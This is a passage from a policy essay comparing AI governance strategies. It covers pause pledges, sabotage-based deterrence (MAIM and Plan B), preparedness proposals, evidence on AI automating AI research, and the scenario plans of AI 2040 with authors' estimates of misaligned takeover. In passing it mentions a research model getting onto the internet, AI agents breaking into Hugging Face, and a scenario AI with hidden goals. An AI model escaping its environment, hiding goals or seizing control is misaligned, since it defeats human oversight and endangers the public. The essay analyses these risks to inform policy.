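If winning alone is worth 12 instead of 8, a company does better by racing, however likely its rivals are to stop. Inspections would then help only if they exposed cheating quickly enough that the cheater gained little before the others resumed. Anthropic's offer amounts to a claim that it is the first sort of company, for which winning alone is worth 8. Outsiders can't easily test that claim because nobody has yet met the offer's conditions.

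On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite a commitment that Anthropic dropped in February. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI progress, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

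Anthropic's June essay contains a reply to part of this criticism. A pause by one company would be only symbolic if it just handed the lead to a less careful developer. This argument is weaker as a defence of trying to be first, because a company that wanted a slowdown could stay slightly behind the leader and add less to the pressure on everyone else. Anthropic might answer that a follower has less influence over the rules and can't study the most dangerous models. But any leading company could say the same, and if they all did, none would slow down.

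Anthropic has unilaterally shown a little restraint by delaying the training of its next model and adopting its 14-day wait, but both steps fall far short of the open-ended pause it used to promise.

### Whether companies follow each other

No reports suggest that a rival's pause prompted OpenAI's pauses, its decision to shelve a model or Anthropic's delay. The known causes were a hack, a model that got onto the internet, poor test results and weak security. A company may have quietly held back because a competitor did, and antitrust law would give it a reason not to say so. But a secret response doesn't reassure competitors, and companies have to see each other stop for one pause to lead to another.

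Alaga and Schuett proposed coordinated pausing for events like the one that led to OpenAI's September pause. A research model had gained access to the internet, and other companies might have been training models that could do the same. Under coordinated pausing, those companies would have been told promptly and would have stopped work on similar models until the cause was found and dealt with. The Paris Call encourages companies to tell each other about serious incidents, but neither it nor the other two pledges requires a company to stop when it hears of one.

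## Deterrence through the threat of sabotage

The companies' pledges give nobody the power to stop a developer that breaks its word. Rival governments may already be able to stop each other's AI projects, because frontier AI depends on large data centres that a hostile state could disable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a strategy based on this vulnerability, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that neither side will attack because the other could destroy it in return.

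In this argument, a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons nobody else could match, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to use them, and they would also be in danger if that state lost control of its AI. So they would rather disable its superintelligence project than let it succeed, and a state that expects this has little reason to try. Ordinary competition in AI would continue.

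In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the US or China could gain such a decisive advantage when they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a state could turn a few months' lead into an unbeatable one through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all AI research without human help. They also think states would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopted MAIM as a doctrine. They propose making those threats more predictable, mainly through talks, inspections and an escalation ladder, which is a series of increasingly severe responses that gives each side a chance to back down.

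### How likely failure has to be

Deterrence works only if a state expects no net gain from a bid for superintelligence. Let V be the value of winning sole control, q the chance that rivals stop the project, and C the harm the state suffers if they do, with V and C both measured relative to not trying. The expected value of a bid is then (1 − q) × V − q × C, so the state holds back if q is at least V / (V + C).

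| Extra harm if rivals stop the project (C) | Chance of failure needed to deter a bid (q) |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A quarter of the prize | 80% |
| As large as the prize | 50% |
| Four times the prize | 20% |

Iskander Rehman of the think tank RAND and colleagues object that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it. The first row of the table shows this case, in which even a small chance of success makes the gamble worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, even if nobody attacked it. If protection cost a fifth of the prize, the figure in the first row would fall from 100 to 80 percent. They add that the threat could still push a state towards safer methods than a recursion, and that rivals would respond more severely to a state that ignored every warning.

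More severe threats raise C, but they also make war more likely, so a rival may not believe them. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. That seems too strong, because holding back is the best choice for each rival if they reliably watch each other and q is high enough. But a government with no past attempts to learn from may overestimate its chance of success and make a bid anyway.

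### Seeing the project

Satellite images can show where a large data centre is, but they can't easily show whether its computers are serving customers or automating AI research. To find out, rivals would have to rely on spies and stolen information. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals would learn plenty this way, because security at most AI laboratories is very lax.

Jason Ross Arnold points out that a sudden advance could still catch states off guard, and Rehman and colleagues worry about sabotage based on poor intelligence. False alarms could be common even if the intelligence were quite good. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is secretly making a bid. If spies would detect a real bid 90 percent of the time, and would report a bid 5 percent of the time when there was none, about half of their warnings would be false. If deterrence reduced the chance of a bid to 1 percent, about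 85 percent would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers. They are right that governments would spy and misread what they found even without MAIM. But a doctrine of acting on such warnings could make the mistakes more harmful. The escalation ladder helps limit that harm, because a mild first response to a false alarm does less damage than a missile strike.

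Deterrence also conflicts with better security. The stronger security that Amodei wants for American companies would make it harder for China to find out what they were doing, or to stop them without using force. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid fortifying their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. A company may struggle to keep out criminals and ordinary spies while remaining vulnerable to a foreign superpower.

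### Stopping it in time

David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, argues that a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have this taking months to years.

Even a year may give rival governments less time to respond than it seems. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the racing scenario of *AI 2040*, in which AI automates coding in early 2030 and superintelligence arrives a year later. Research on AI software runs at five times today's speed at the start, 25 times by mid-year and 250 times late in the year. If a rival government took a month to decide what to do in mid-2030, the project would meanwhile make about two years of progress at today's pace. Late in the year, it would make about 20 years of progress in a month. Governments would therefore be tempted to act early,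 when the evidence was weakest.

Sabotage is also unlikely to end a project permanently, since the owners can repair the damage and would still know how to build the AI. *Against racing to AGI* therefore argues that deterrence would slow AI development for a while but not halt it for good. Both sides would slow down because each would be holding the other back, whereas a race speeds both up. The paper argues that deterrence is most useful if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close and the world has few other ways to prevent it.

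### Agreeing on what provokes a response

Critics also object that MAIM has no clear redlines, the points at which a state would respond with sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose full recursion as a redline. They accept that "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone, but they don't think deterrence needs an exact threshold. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid.

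But a blackout is sudden and everyone notices it, whereas companies automate research a little at a time. A developer could keep reducing the human share of the work without any single step seeming serious enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections would eventually let governments enforce earlier and more precise limits. Until then, they would have governments rely on continuing talks and, if those failed, on mild sabotage as a warning.

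Opinions also differ on who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence against a state seeking total power, though they accept that most people don't yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to change as officials come to understand the stakes. If norms don't change in time, a government that sabotages a foreign company's data centre will look as if it started the conflict.

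MAIM threatens governments, but private companies do most frontier research. An American company could begin a recursion before the White House had decided whether to allow one. The threat would restrain that company only if the US government took it seriously and had the power to make the company stop, so deterrence between states may depend on domestic pacing rules. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis doubt that governments have enough foresight to respond aggressively to a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology as part of their job. This makes it plausible that states will have the means to respond, but their leaders may still not decide in time.

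### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

MAIM and nuclear deterrence both depend on each side remaining vulnerable. A heavily fortified AI project could alarm rivals much as a perfect missile shield would, because either would let its owner act without fear of the consequences.

The main difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is that under MAIM a state has to act before the harm occurs, on incomplete evidence about what a rival is building. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, unlike the US and China, had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

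Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a victim could reliably tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage deters a project even if nobody can identify the saboteur. This is reasonable when the aim is just to make the project fail, but it is a weak defence of using mild sabotage as a warning. A developer whose training run fails for no clear reason may blame its own engineers. If it blames the wrong country, it could start a conflict.

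Friedman objects that mutually assured compute destruction, the threat that enforces Plan A, gives the owner of a data centre a reason to use it before an enemy can disable it. Under nuclear deterrence, a government can wait to be sure it is under attack because its missiles can survive a first strike.

More countries may also become involved. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Under MAIM, such a state has some reassurance as long as the leading projects stay visible and vulnerable.

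### Plan B: sabotage to gain a lead

*AI 2040* includes a different strategy based on sabotage, called Plan B. The US would hold back China's AI programme, slow its own and use the extra time for safety. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh describes a lead of at least a year, which the US would spend having the most capable AIs that people could still control do safety research. Greenblatt (2025) puts the lead at one to three years.

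| | MAIM | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A standoff in which nobody gains sole control | An American lead long enough to make AI safe |
| Possible targets | Any state that makes a bid | China and other projects that refuse to cooperate |
| Use of sabotage | A threat, with mild attacks if warnings fail | A continuing campaign to keep rivals behind |

It would take a lot of sabotage to give the US time for safety work. If China is eight months behind and American companies stop advancing, the US has to cut China's pace to two-thirds of normal for China to take a year to catch up, and to less than a quarter for it to take three years. The US would need to slow China less if Chinese progress depended heavily on copying American models. But China would probably sabotage American projects in return. If that halved the pace of American research, the US could do only a year's worth of safety work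 during a two-year lead.

In Hamamoto's account of the scenario, the president promises frontier AI to countries that join an American coalition and treats the others as adversaries. The leading American companies merge into one project under the president's ultimate control. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the US first tries to negotiate, but the talks fail because it won't let China check American compliance. The conflict grows from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president faces a choice between handing control to AIs and moving closer to war. The AI Futures Project left the ending ambiguous, as it did with its other shorter scenarios.

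Kokotajlo and his co-authors have "complicated feelings" about Plan B, which they give an 8 to 15 percent chance of happening. It might gain more time than a leading company could by slowing down alone, but they consider even a well-executed version "significantly worse than Plan A or Plan S", largely because of the risk of war. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimates that the period from automated coding to AI capable of taking over would last about one year in a race and about six under Plan A. Under Plan B, he estimates that it would last about two years if the US used cyberattacks and pressure on supply chains, and about three if it also used physical force. By these estimates, adding physical force would gain only about one more year, at a much greater risk of war.

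They also fear that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. This would combine the dangers of racing with more concentrated power and an earlier conflict. A president who had merged the country's AI companies and attacked China's would be under great pressure to use the lead for military advantage, and pausing during the conflict would look reckless. Leaders could also claim that national security required secrecy, and Marsh thinks this secrecy would make it easier for them to amass power.

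Even with a large lead, the US would still have to find a way to end the race. Marsh sees four possible outcomes. The US could use its AI to impose its will on China, or hand control to AIs that might be misaligned. China could foresee either of these and escalate, possibly to a world war. Or the two countries could still make a deal, but in worse conditions than before.

### From a standoff to an agreement

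Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. They argue that wary rivals won't accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. The threat of sabotage gives each state some power to enforce a deal, and states that fear a mistaken attack have a reason to let inspectors in. Inspections could then gradually replace spying and sabotage. MIRI's treaty would likewise keep force as a last resort.

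A standoff could also make a deal harder. States that fear sabotage have reason to hide their data centres and the number of chips they own, and a later agreement would depend on finding those chips. Marsh expects verification to be harder after years of hostile chip production, with more at stake and less reliable information on both sides. If the US became better able to sabotage China, China could be keener to negotiate, because it would expect to do worse without a deal. But the US might then see less reason to make one, and China would have more reason to prepare for a fight.

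Marsh would start planning a narrow deal as soon as possible. The two countries would begin by sharing information about their AI progress and checking each other's large data centres, and neither would have to slow down at first. These checks would also provide the visibility that MAIM needs, so the two governments could start them without a standoff first.

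## Preparing for advanced AI without slowing it

Inspections don't have to slow developers down, and governments could make many other preparations without burdening them much. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, therefore reject the idea that safer AI always means slower AI. They propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well later, in case they have to.

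Their argument depends on four assumptions:

- There is a real chance that AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that this will happen within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to manage it.
- A technology with major military uses will sooner or later need some government oversight.
- Capable institutions take years to build, so governments can't wait until the technology arrives.

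Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to preparing. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of helping would easily justify a measure. The argument is convincing for money. The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the 23 recommendations on Noahpinion, wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. That is about an eight-thousandth of what America's biggest technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year. Political capital is scarcer. By Winter and Bullock's count, only 27 bills became law in 2023, so a Congress that passes a modest AI law may not return to the subject for years.

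Making AI safer can also help avoid a slowdown. The Institute for Progress fears that AI disasters would provoke crude restrictions, such as broad bans on new data centres. New York has already paused permits for the largest ones, and 14 states are considering moratoriums. Much of the opposition to data centres has little to do with dangerous AI, but a serious accident would strengthen it.

Speed and safety still conflict, though. A company loses almost nothing by reporting a danger to the government, but it may lose a great deal if the government then blocks its best model. Preparation mostly postpones the decision about whether to block a model and lets officials make it with better information.

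### What radical optionality would do now

Several of Winter and Bullock's measures would give the government information about what companies are building. Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive details to a federal agency in confidence. Auditors would later check whether the policies were adequate and whether companies followed them. Early warning of a danger would leave officials more options than they would have after a release, when they may only be able to limit the damage. The burden would be small. An abandoned Biden-era rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

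Companies may leave the worst news out of their reports, so whistleblowers need protection too. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock would protect anyone at a frontier company who tells the government about a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law. They would also have government and independent testers examine models, and would create secure channels for companies, agencies and allied countries to share what they learn. In an emergency, these groups could then act together without first settling who may see secret information.

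A government can delay the release of a dangerous model only if no foreign power has already stolen it, so better security keeps that option open. Winter and Bullock want detailed voluntary security standards, with federal contracts as a reward for meeting them. They also want the government to hire more experts than current rules require and to keep a reserve of specialists from private companies to call on in a crisis.

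When legislators write rules, regulators should be able to update them. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its best reasoning model. A regulator could have changed the bill's definition quickly, but the legislature would have needed to pass a new bill. Lawmakers can also write conditional rules, which take effect only if AI reaches a stated level of ability or danger.

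Finally, Winter and Bullock don't want Congress to override state AI laws before deciding what should replace them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a larger bill. Since federal laws are hard to pass or repeal, the moratorium could have left the country with neither state nor federal rules for most of a decade.

Some critics fear that a government with new regulatory powers will look for excuses to use them. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of this danger, so the list gives the government much more knowledge than power. They cite a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish an American company over a contract negotiation. They would rely on oversight by elected officials, and they suggest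 that governments should use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

### Where the Institute for Progress goes further

The Institute for Progress also supports transparency, testing and expert staff, and suggests how a government might use them. It proposes that CAISI draft thresholds for dangerous automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and researchers from the riskiest work to safety research, defences against misuse, or serving customers and building new applications. This would resemble the AI Futures Project's minimum compute shares, except that companies could do as they liked until they reached a threshold.

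Nobody would have to commit to these guidelines in advance, which makes them easier to write but also means companies and officials could argue about them just when they needed to act. The Institute for Progress doesn't propose any thresholds, and setting them is much of the hard work.

It would put far more effort than Winter and Bullock into the kind of technology Plan A depends on to check how others use their chips. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it. Without better tools, governments might be able to verify only that a data centre is switched off, so an agreement to slow down would turn into an agreement to stop. A new consortium of government and industry would build a pilot data centre and give engineers hardware to experiment on. It would also run a contest in which teams operate small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected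 or proving that a rival cheated. This should expose weaknesses before a hostile government can exploit them.

The proposals differ most on the race with China. The Institute for Progress wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and faster approval of American power lines and data centres. It estimates that the US lead could grow from about eight months to more than two years in the best case. American companies could use the extra time to be careful, but nothing in the recommendations would make them do so, and the extra compute could hasten takeoff. Winter and Bullock's measures would be useful at almost any speed, while the value of a longer lead depends on how the leader uses it.

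### Defensive acceleration and AI as normal technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a related approach called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He thinks rapid progress in every direction may help attackers more than defenders, while restricting technology tends to concentrate power. He would therefore speed up technologies that make people easier to protect, such as secure software, vaccines, clean indoor air and tools for checking information. The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic, because he wants protection that doesn't depend on one powerful authority.

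The Institute for Progress's proposals include using AI to find and repair flaws in widely used software, and to translate old code into programming languages that prevent whole classes of error. With better defences, society could live safely with more capable AI, so the government wouldn't have to slow companies down as early. The think tank believes the US government would not have needed to restrict the release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, if computer systems had been highly secure and defenders had been able to fix new flaws quickly.

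However, the Institute for Progress estimated that defenders had only about four months to prepare, because it expected Chinese organisations to be able to use a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026. Biological attacks are even harder to defend against, because an attacker mostly needs knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders can't rely on software updates and need factories, stockpiles and better ventilation. The think tank recommends spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system for new germs.

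In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin went beyond defence and suggested giving the world the ability to cut its available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Powerful chips would work only with regular approval from several international bodies, much like the kill switch in Plan A. He would turn to the measure only if making companies legally liable for harm seemed too weak.

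Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that such an emergency is coming. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that AI methods may improve quickly, but people still have to turn them into products, learn to use them and reorganise their work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They expect the largest effects to take decades.

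Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting who may build or obtain powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation. They argue that as training gets cheaper, more people can do it, so governments would need increasingly intrusive measures to stop them. The restrictions would also concentrate power in a few companies and leave society badly exposed if one dangerous model got out. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a criminal, so email providers and browsers are better placed than the model's developer to stop fraud.

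Like Winter and Bullock, they favour transparency and more technical expertise in government, so people who disagree about superintelligence can support many of the same measures. But slow adoption in hospitals and schools is weak evidence about AI research, because AI companies can use a new model the day they finish it, without waiting for customers or regulators. Faster research might still take a long time to change medicine or manufacturing, but it could change hacking very quickly. Attackers don't need their targets to adopt AI, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

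### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The case for waiting is much weaker if AI is about to improve faster than governments can respond. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some experts see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming and could bring a rapid acceleration, while others see AI as another ordinary software tool.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) provides the best evidence against a speed-up. It examined the company's whole research process and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration". AI had automated some parts of the work, but people were still involved. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. An internal index of model capability had risen steadily, and Gemini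 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

On 29 November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed, describing AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He also credited it with the faster release schedule, but Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that he didn't claim the process runs by itself. The company released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so frequent releases needn't mean that capability is rising faster. AI may also be helping the company keep up its old pace without hiring many more employees. Kavukcuoglu's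 remark and the October finding can therefore both be true, but only the finding rests on published measurements.

METR, by contrast, calculates that pretraining loss at OpenAI has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The loss measures how well OpenAI's base models predict the company's own code. The change is striking because standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, but the figure doesn't separate the contribution of AI researchers from that of human ideas or extra effort on pretraining. It also compares 2026 with years in which loss barely moved even though the models became much more capable, so it doesn't mean that AI progress has sped up sevenfold.

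Jaffe and Sherburn tested a narrower skill in *TasteVal*, published in October. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions, and the same coding agent ran every experiment. They found that Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

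This is strong evidence that AI can choose experiments well, which many people expected to remain a human strength. It doesn't show how much AI speeds up a company's research overall. AI agents have also done badly on longer assignments. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) described one such failure in July, though agents have improved since then.

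The *TasteVal* result matters because chips may limit research more than ideas do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies two main obstacles to a runaway acceleration. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* expects each leading company's effective workforce to grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then hundreds of thousands, within a year or two. Most of those automated workers would be waiting for chips unless they could learn more from each experiment, an ability *TasteVal* measures. Forethought thinks such improvements could overcome both obstacles and produce dramatically more advanced AI within months.

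Even if research hasn't sped up much so far, it could speed up suddenly later. Suppose AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast as people would, while people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI's share is a, research as a whole goes 1 / ((1 − a) + a / 100) times as fast as before.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
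| 100% | 100 times |

Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, but automating the last tenth multiplies it by 11. A company could therefore truthfully report little acceleration until shortly before its research sped up a great deal. But some delays, such as waiting for chips and training runs, aren't human work. If they took up a tenth of the original time and AI couldn't shorten them, research would never go more than ten times as fast.

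Forecasts of when AI will do nearly all AI research vary. In METR's simple model, which the Institute for Progress cites, AI automates more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and is working towards an automated researcher by March 2028.

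### If takeoff lasts only months

OpenAI's target is about 15 months away, but Winter and Bullock themselves say governments need years to hire experts, set up secure testing and write good rules. Critics can fairly object that institutions built this slowly would be useless in a takeoff lasting months.

Even institutions that were ready in time might work too slowly. If AI research ran at 12 times today's speed, a company's quarterly report would cover what is now three years' worth of progress. Rapid incident reports would lag less. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills before Congress, would give companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including those involving models they use only internally. At the same speed, that is about five weeks' worth of progress.

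A well-informed government might also lack the power to act. Winter and Bullock would give officials plenty of information about a dangerous model but no new emergency power to stop its training. Congress could add that power once the danger became clear in a slow takeoff, but probably not in a fast one.

Supporters of preparation reply that any slowdown would need the same capacity. Minimum compute shares need auditors who understand AI research, and a treaty needs inspectors and trustworthy monitoring equipment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that society couldn't stop the creation of superintelligence today even if it wanted to. He quotes researchers who warn that the necessary technology "must be developed before it is needed". So the objection is a good reason to prepare faster, and people who want an immediate slowdown have as much reason as anyone to support the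 preparations.

Preparation also lets a government wait longer before it intervenes. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every three months, as efficiency on *TasteVal* has done. A government that needs 12 months to act must start when the ability is at a sixteenth of the dangerous level, because the ability will double four times in those months. At that point, many people will doubt there is a problem. A government that needs only three months can wait until the ability is at half the dangerous level, when the evidence is better and companies have lost less time. If the doubling time shrank to one month during takeoff, even the faster government would have to start at an eighth of the dangerous level.

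To act within three months, officials would need legal authority before the danger appeared. Winter and Bullock's conditional rules could provide it. Congress could decide now which test results would let an agency halt a training run, and the law would not slow development until a model produced those results.

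## How scenarios account for futures they do not write out

A detailed scenario can follow only one future, whereas a law that takes effect only if AI reaches a certain level prepares a government for several. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in the foreword to *AI 2027* that being concrete meant "depicting one of many possible futures".

Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. *AI 2027* is a chain of best guesses about what would happen next. If a story contains 20 such guesses, and each has a 90 percent chance of being right given that all the earlier ones were, the whole story has about a 12 percent chance of coming true (0.9²⁰). At 80 percent per guess, the chance falls to about 1 percent. Lifland therefore said in his AXRP interview that the aim was to make the story as plausible as possible for its level of detail.

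Choosing the most likely event every time also produces a story with too few surprises. If 20 unrelated shocks, such as a war or a stock market crash, each have a 10 percent chance of happening, a writer who always picks the more likely outcome leaves out all 20, although on average two will happen. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* defends the stranger events in *AI 2040* on these grounds. But a writer who adds two shocks will probably pick the wrong two, so readers still need some account of the paths the story leaves out.

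### Ways to mark the other paths

*AI 2027* includes a second ending, which is a simple and vivid way to present an alternative. But both endings share everything up to the committee's vote, including Agent-4's hidden goals, so neither shows what would have happened if OpenBrain's training had worked, or if another American company had been a few weeks behind.

*AI 2040* narrates Plan A year by year and briefly sketches each alternative. Lifland's comparison supplement assigns probabilities to the plans, with an "other" category for everything else.

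Barnett and Scher's 2025 report for MIRI examines what could go wrong under each of four ways of governing AI instead of following one main story: an international halt, a US national project, light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends mapping many strategies this way before exploring any in depth, because the first few branches of the tree of possibilities contain most of the probability. It reports that Barnett and Scher prefer a halt partly because a halt depends on the fewest conditions. Counting conditions can mislead, though, because their likelihood also matters. A plan that needs three independent things, each 80 percent likely, has about an even chance of working, which is much better than a plan that needs only one thing, such as a treaty, with a 20 percent chance.

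*Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, builds its scenarios from two variables: whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. It has five core scenarios, each with two paths, for ten endings in all. The two variables give only four combinations, so at least two scenarios must share a combination and differ in some other way.

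Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) call part of their method morphological analysis. Researchers list the uncertain factors and the values each could take, then look for combinations that make sense together. Six factors with three values each would give 729 combinations, so the researchers still have to choose a few. The method makes it harder to overlook a possibility, and in one of the resulting scenarios AI capabilities plateau.

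| Method | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative endings | *AI 2027* | Futures that split off before the decision point |
| Short sketches | *AI 2040* | Problems that only a detailed account would expose |
| Probabilities with an "other" category | Lifland's supplement | What happens inside "other" |
| Tree of governance regimes | Barnett and Scher | Large differences between futures under the same regime |
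| Combinations of key variables | Centre for Future Generations | Which combination is most likely |

### Where the lettered plans come from

The letters in *AI 2040* come from a list in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which sorted futures by how much political will there would be to deal with misaligned AI and how much time that would allow for safety work. Ryan Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others.

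| Plan | Greenblatt's list, 2025 | *AI 2040*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation gives about ten years | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown |
| B | The US government secures a lead of one to three years | The US sabotages China's AI programme to gain time |
| C | The leading company uses its lead of two to nine months | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety |
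| D | A small team inside a company gets limited compute for safety | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1 percent of resources for safety |
| E | Even less political will than in Plan D | As in Plan D, but with less than 1 percent for safety |

Safety researchers mostly can't control how much political will there is, so Greenblatt's list helps them work out what to do in whatever situation arises. *AI 2040* turns the list into choices that an American president faces in 2029, and adds Plan S, an indefinite halt. Framing the plans as choices suits a document meant to persuade policymakers, but it makes the alternatives look tidier than they are.

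Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that the flowchart of plans leaves out some options. For example, the US could slow down alone and hope that China followed, and many deals are possible besides Plan A and Plan S. The plans also overlap. He described very strict export controls as a moderate form of Plan B, but the supplement lists export controls under Plan C+. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same events and give Plan B different odds.

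### Plans C, C+ and D

In Hamamoto's account of the Plan C sketch, a new president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to company bosses, China and other governments. Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea push for a deal that would prevent an intelligence explosion and let countries like them run their own frontier projects. China insists on checking American compliance itself, but the US won't admit Chinese inspectors to its data centres, so the talks fail. The leading company grudgingly pauses just before it can fully automate AI research. Its competitors catch up, China gets closer, and the companies tell the president that they can devote 20 percent of their compute to safety and still outpace China. Research then speeds up again.

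The authors call Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", because a few months is too short for safety teams that are small, rushed and too optimistic about their own work. But they disagree widely about how dangerous it is. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the lead author, put the chance of a misaligned takeover at about 70 percent, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50 percent, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20 percent.

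In the supplement's Plan C, the leading company slows down by at least a month without any domestic regulation. In Plan C+, regulation slows American companies by at least two months, and the US doesn't sabotage China. The AI Futures Project's pacing rules would count as Plan C+ if the US adopted them without a deal. A measure that Kokotajlo recommended to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September would also count, on the same condition. He cited estimates that leading companies use around half their compute for AI research and development, and argued for cutting that to about 10 percent.

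Plan D is the default. The president promises light regulation, and companies automate AI research and race each other while calling it "responsible scaling". They publish long reports on their models and brief the government, but nobody slows them down. The authors call this plan "atrocious". They expect companies to lose control of their AI and fear that a chief executive or president who kept control could become a dictator. They also think other countries might go to war rather than submit to whoever won. One of the six authors is less pessimistic about losing control and puts the chance at around 40 percent.

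Neither sketch has its own ending. The Plan C sketch refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and the Plan D sketch refers them to the race ending. This avoids repeating much the same story, but the endings match the plans only loosely, especially for Plan C. In the slowdown ending, the president forces rival companies to sell their compute to OpenBrain, which is far more government intervention than the supplement's definition of Plan C allows. Humans also keep control in that ending, which makes it one of Plan C's luckier outcomes, since Lifland thinks Plan C would more likely than not end in a takeover.

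### The authors' estimates

Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if the US attempted it from early 2029. The last column of Hamamoto's summary of the supplement shows the range of odds that five of the six authors gave for each plan actually happening.

| Plan | Takeoff, from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds of happening |
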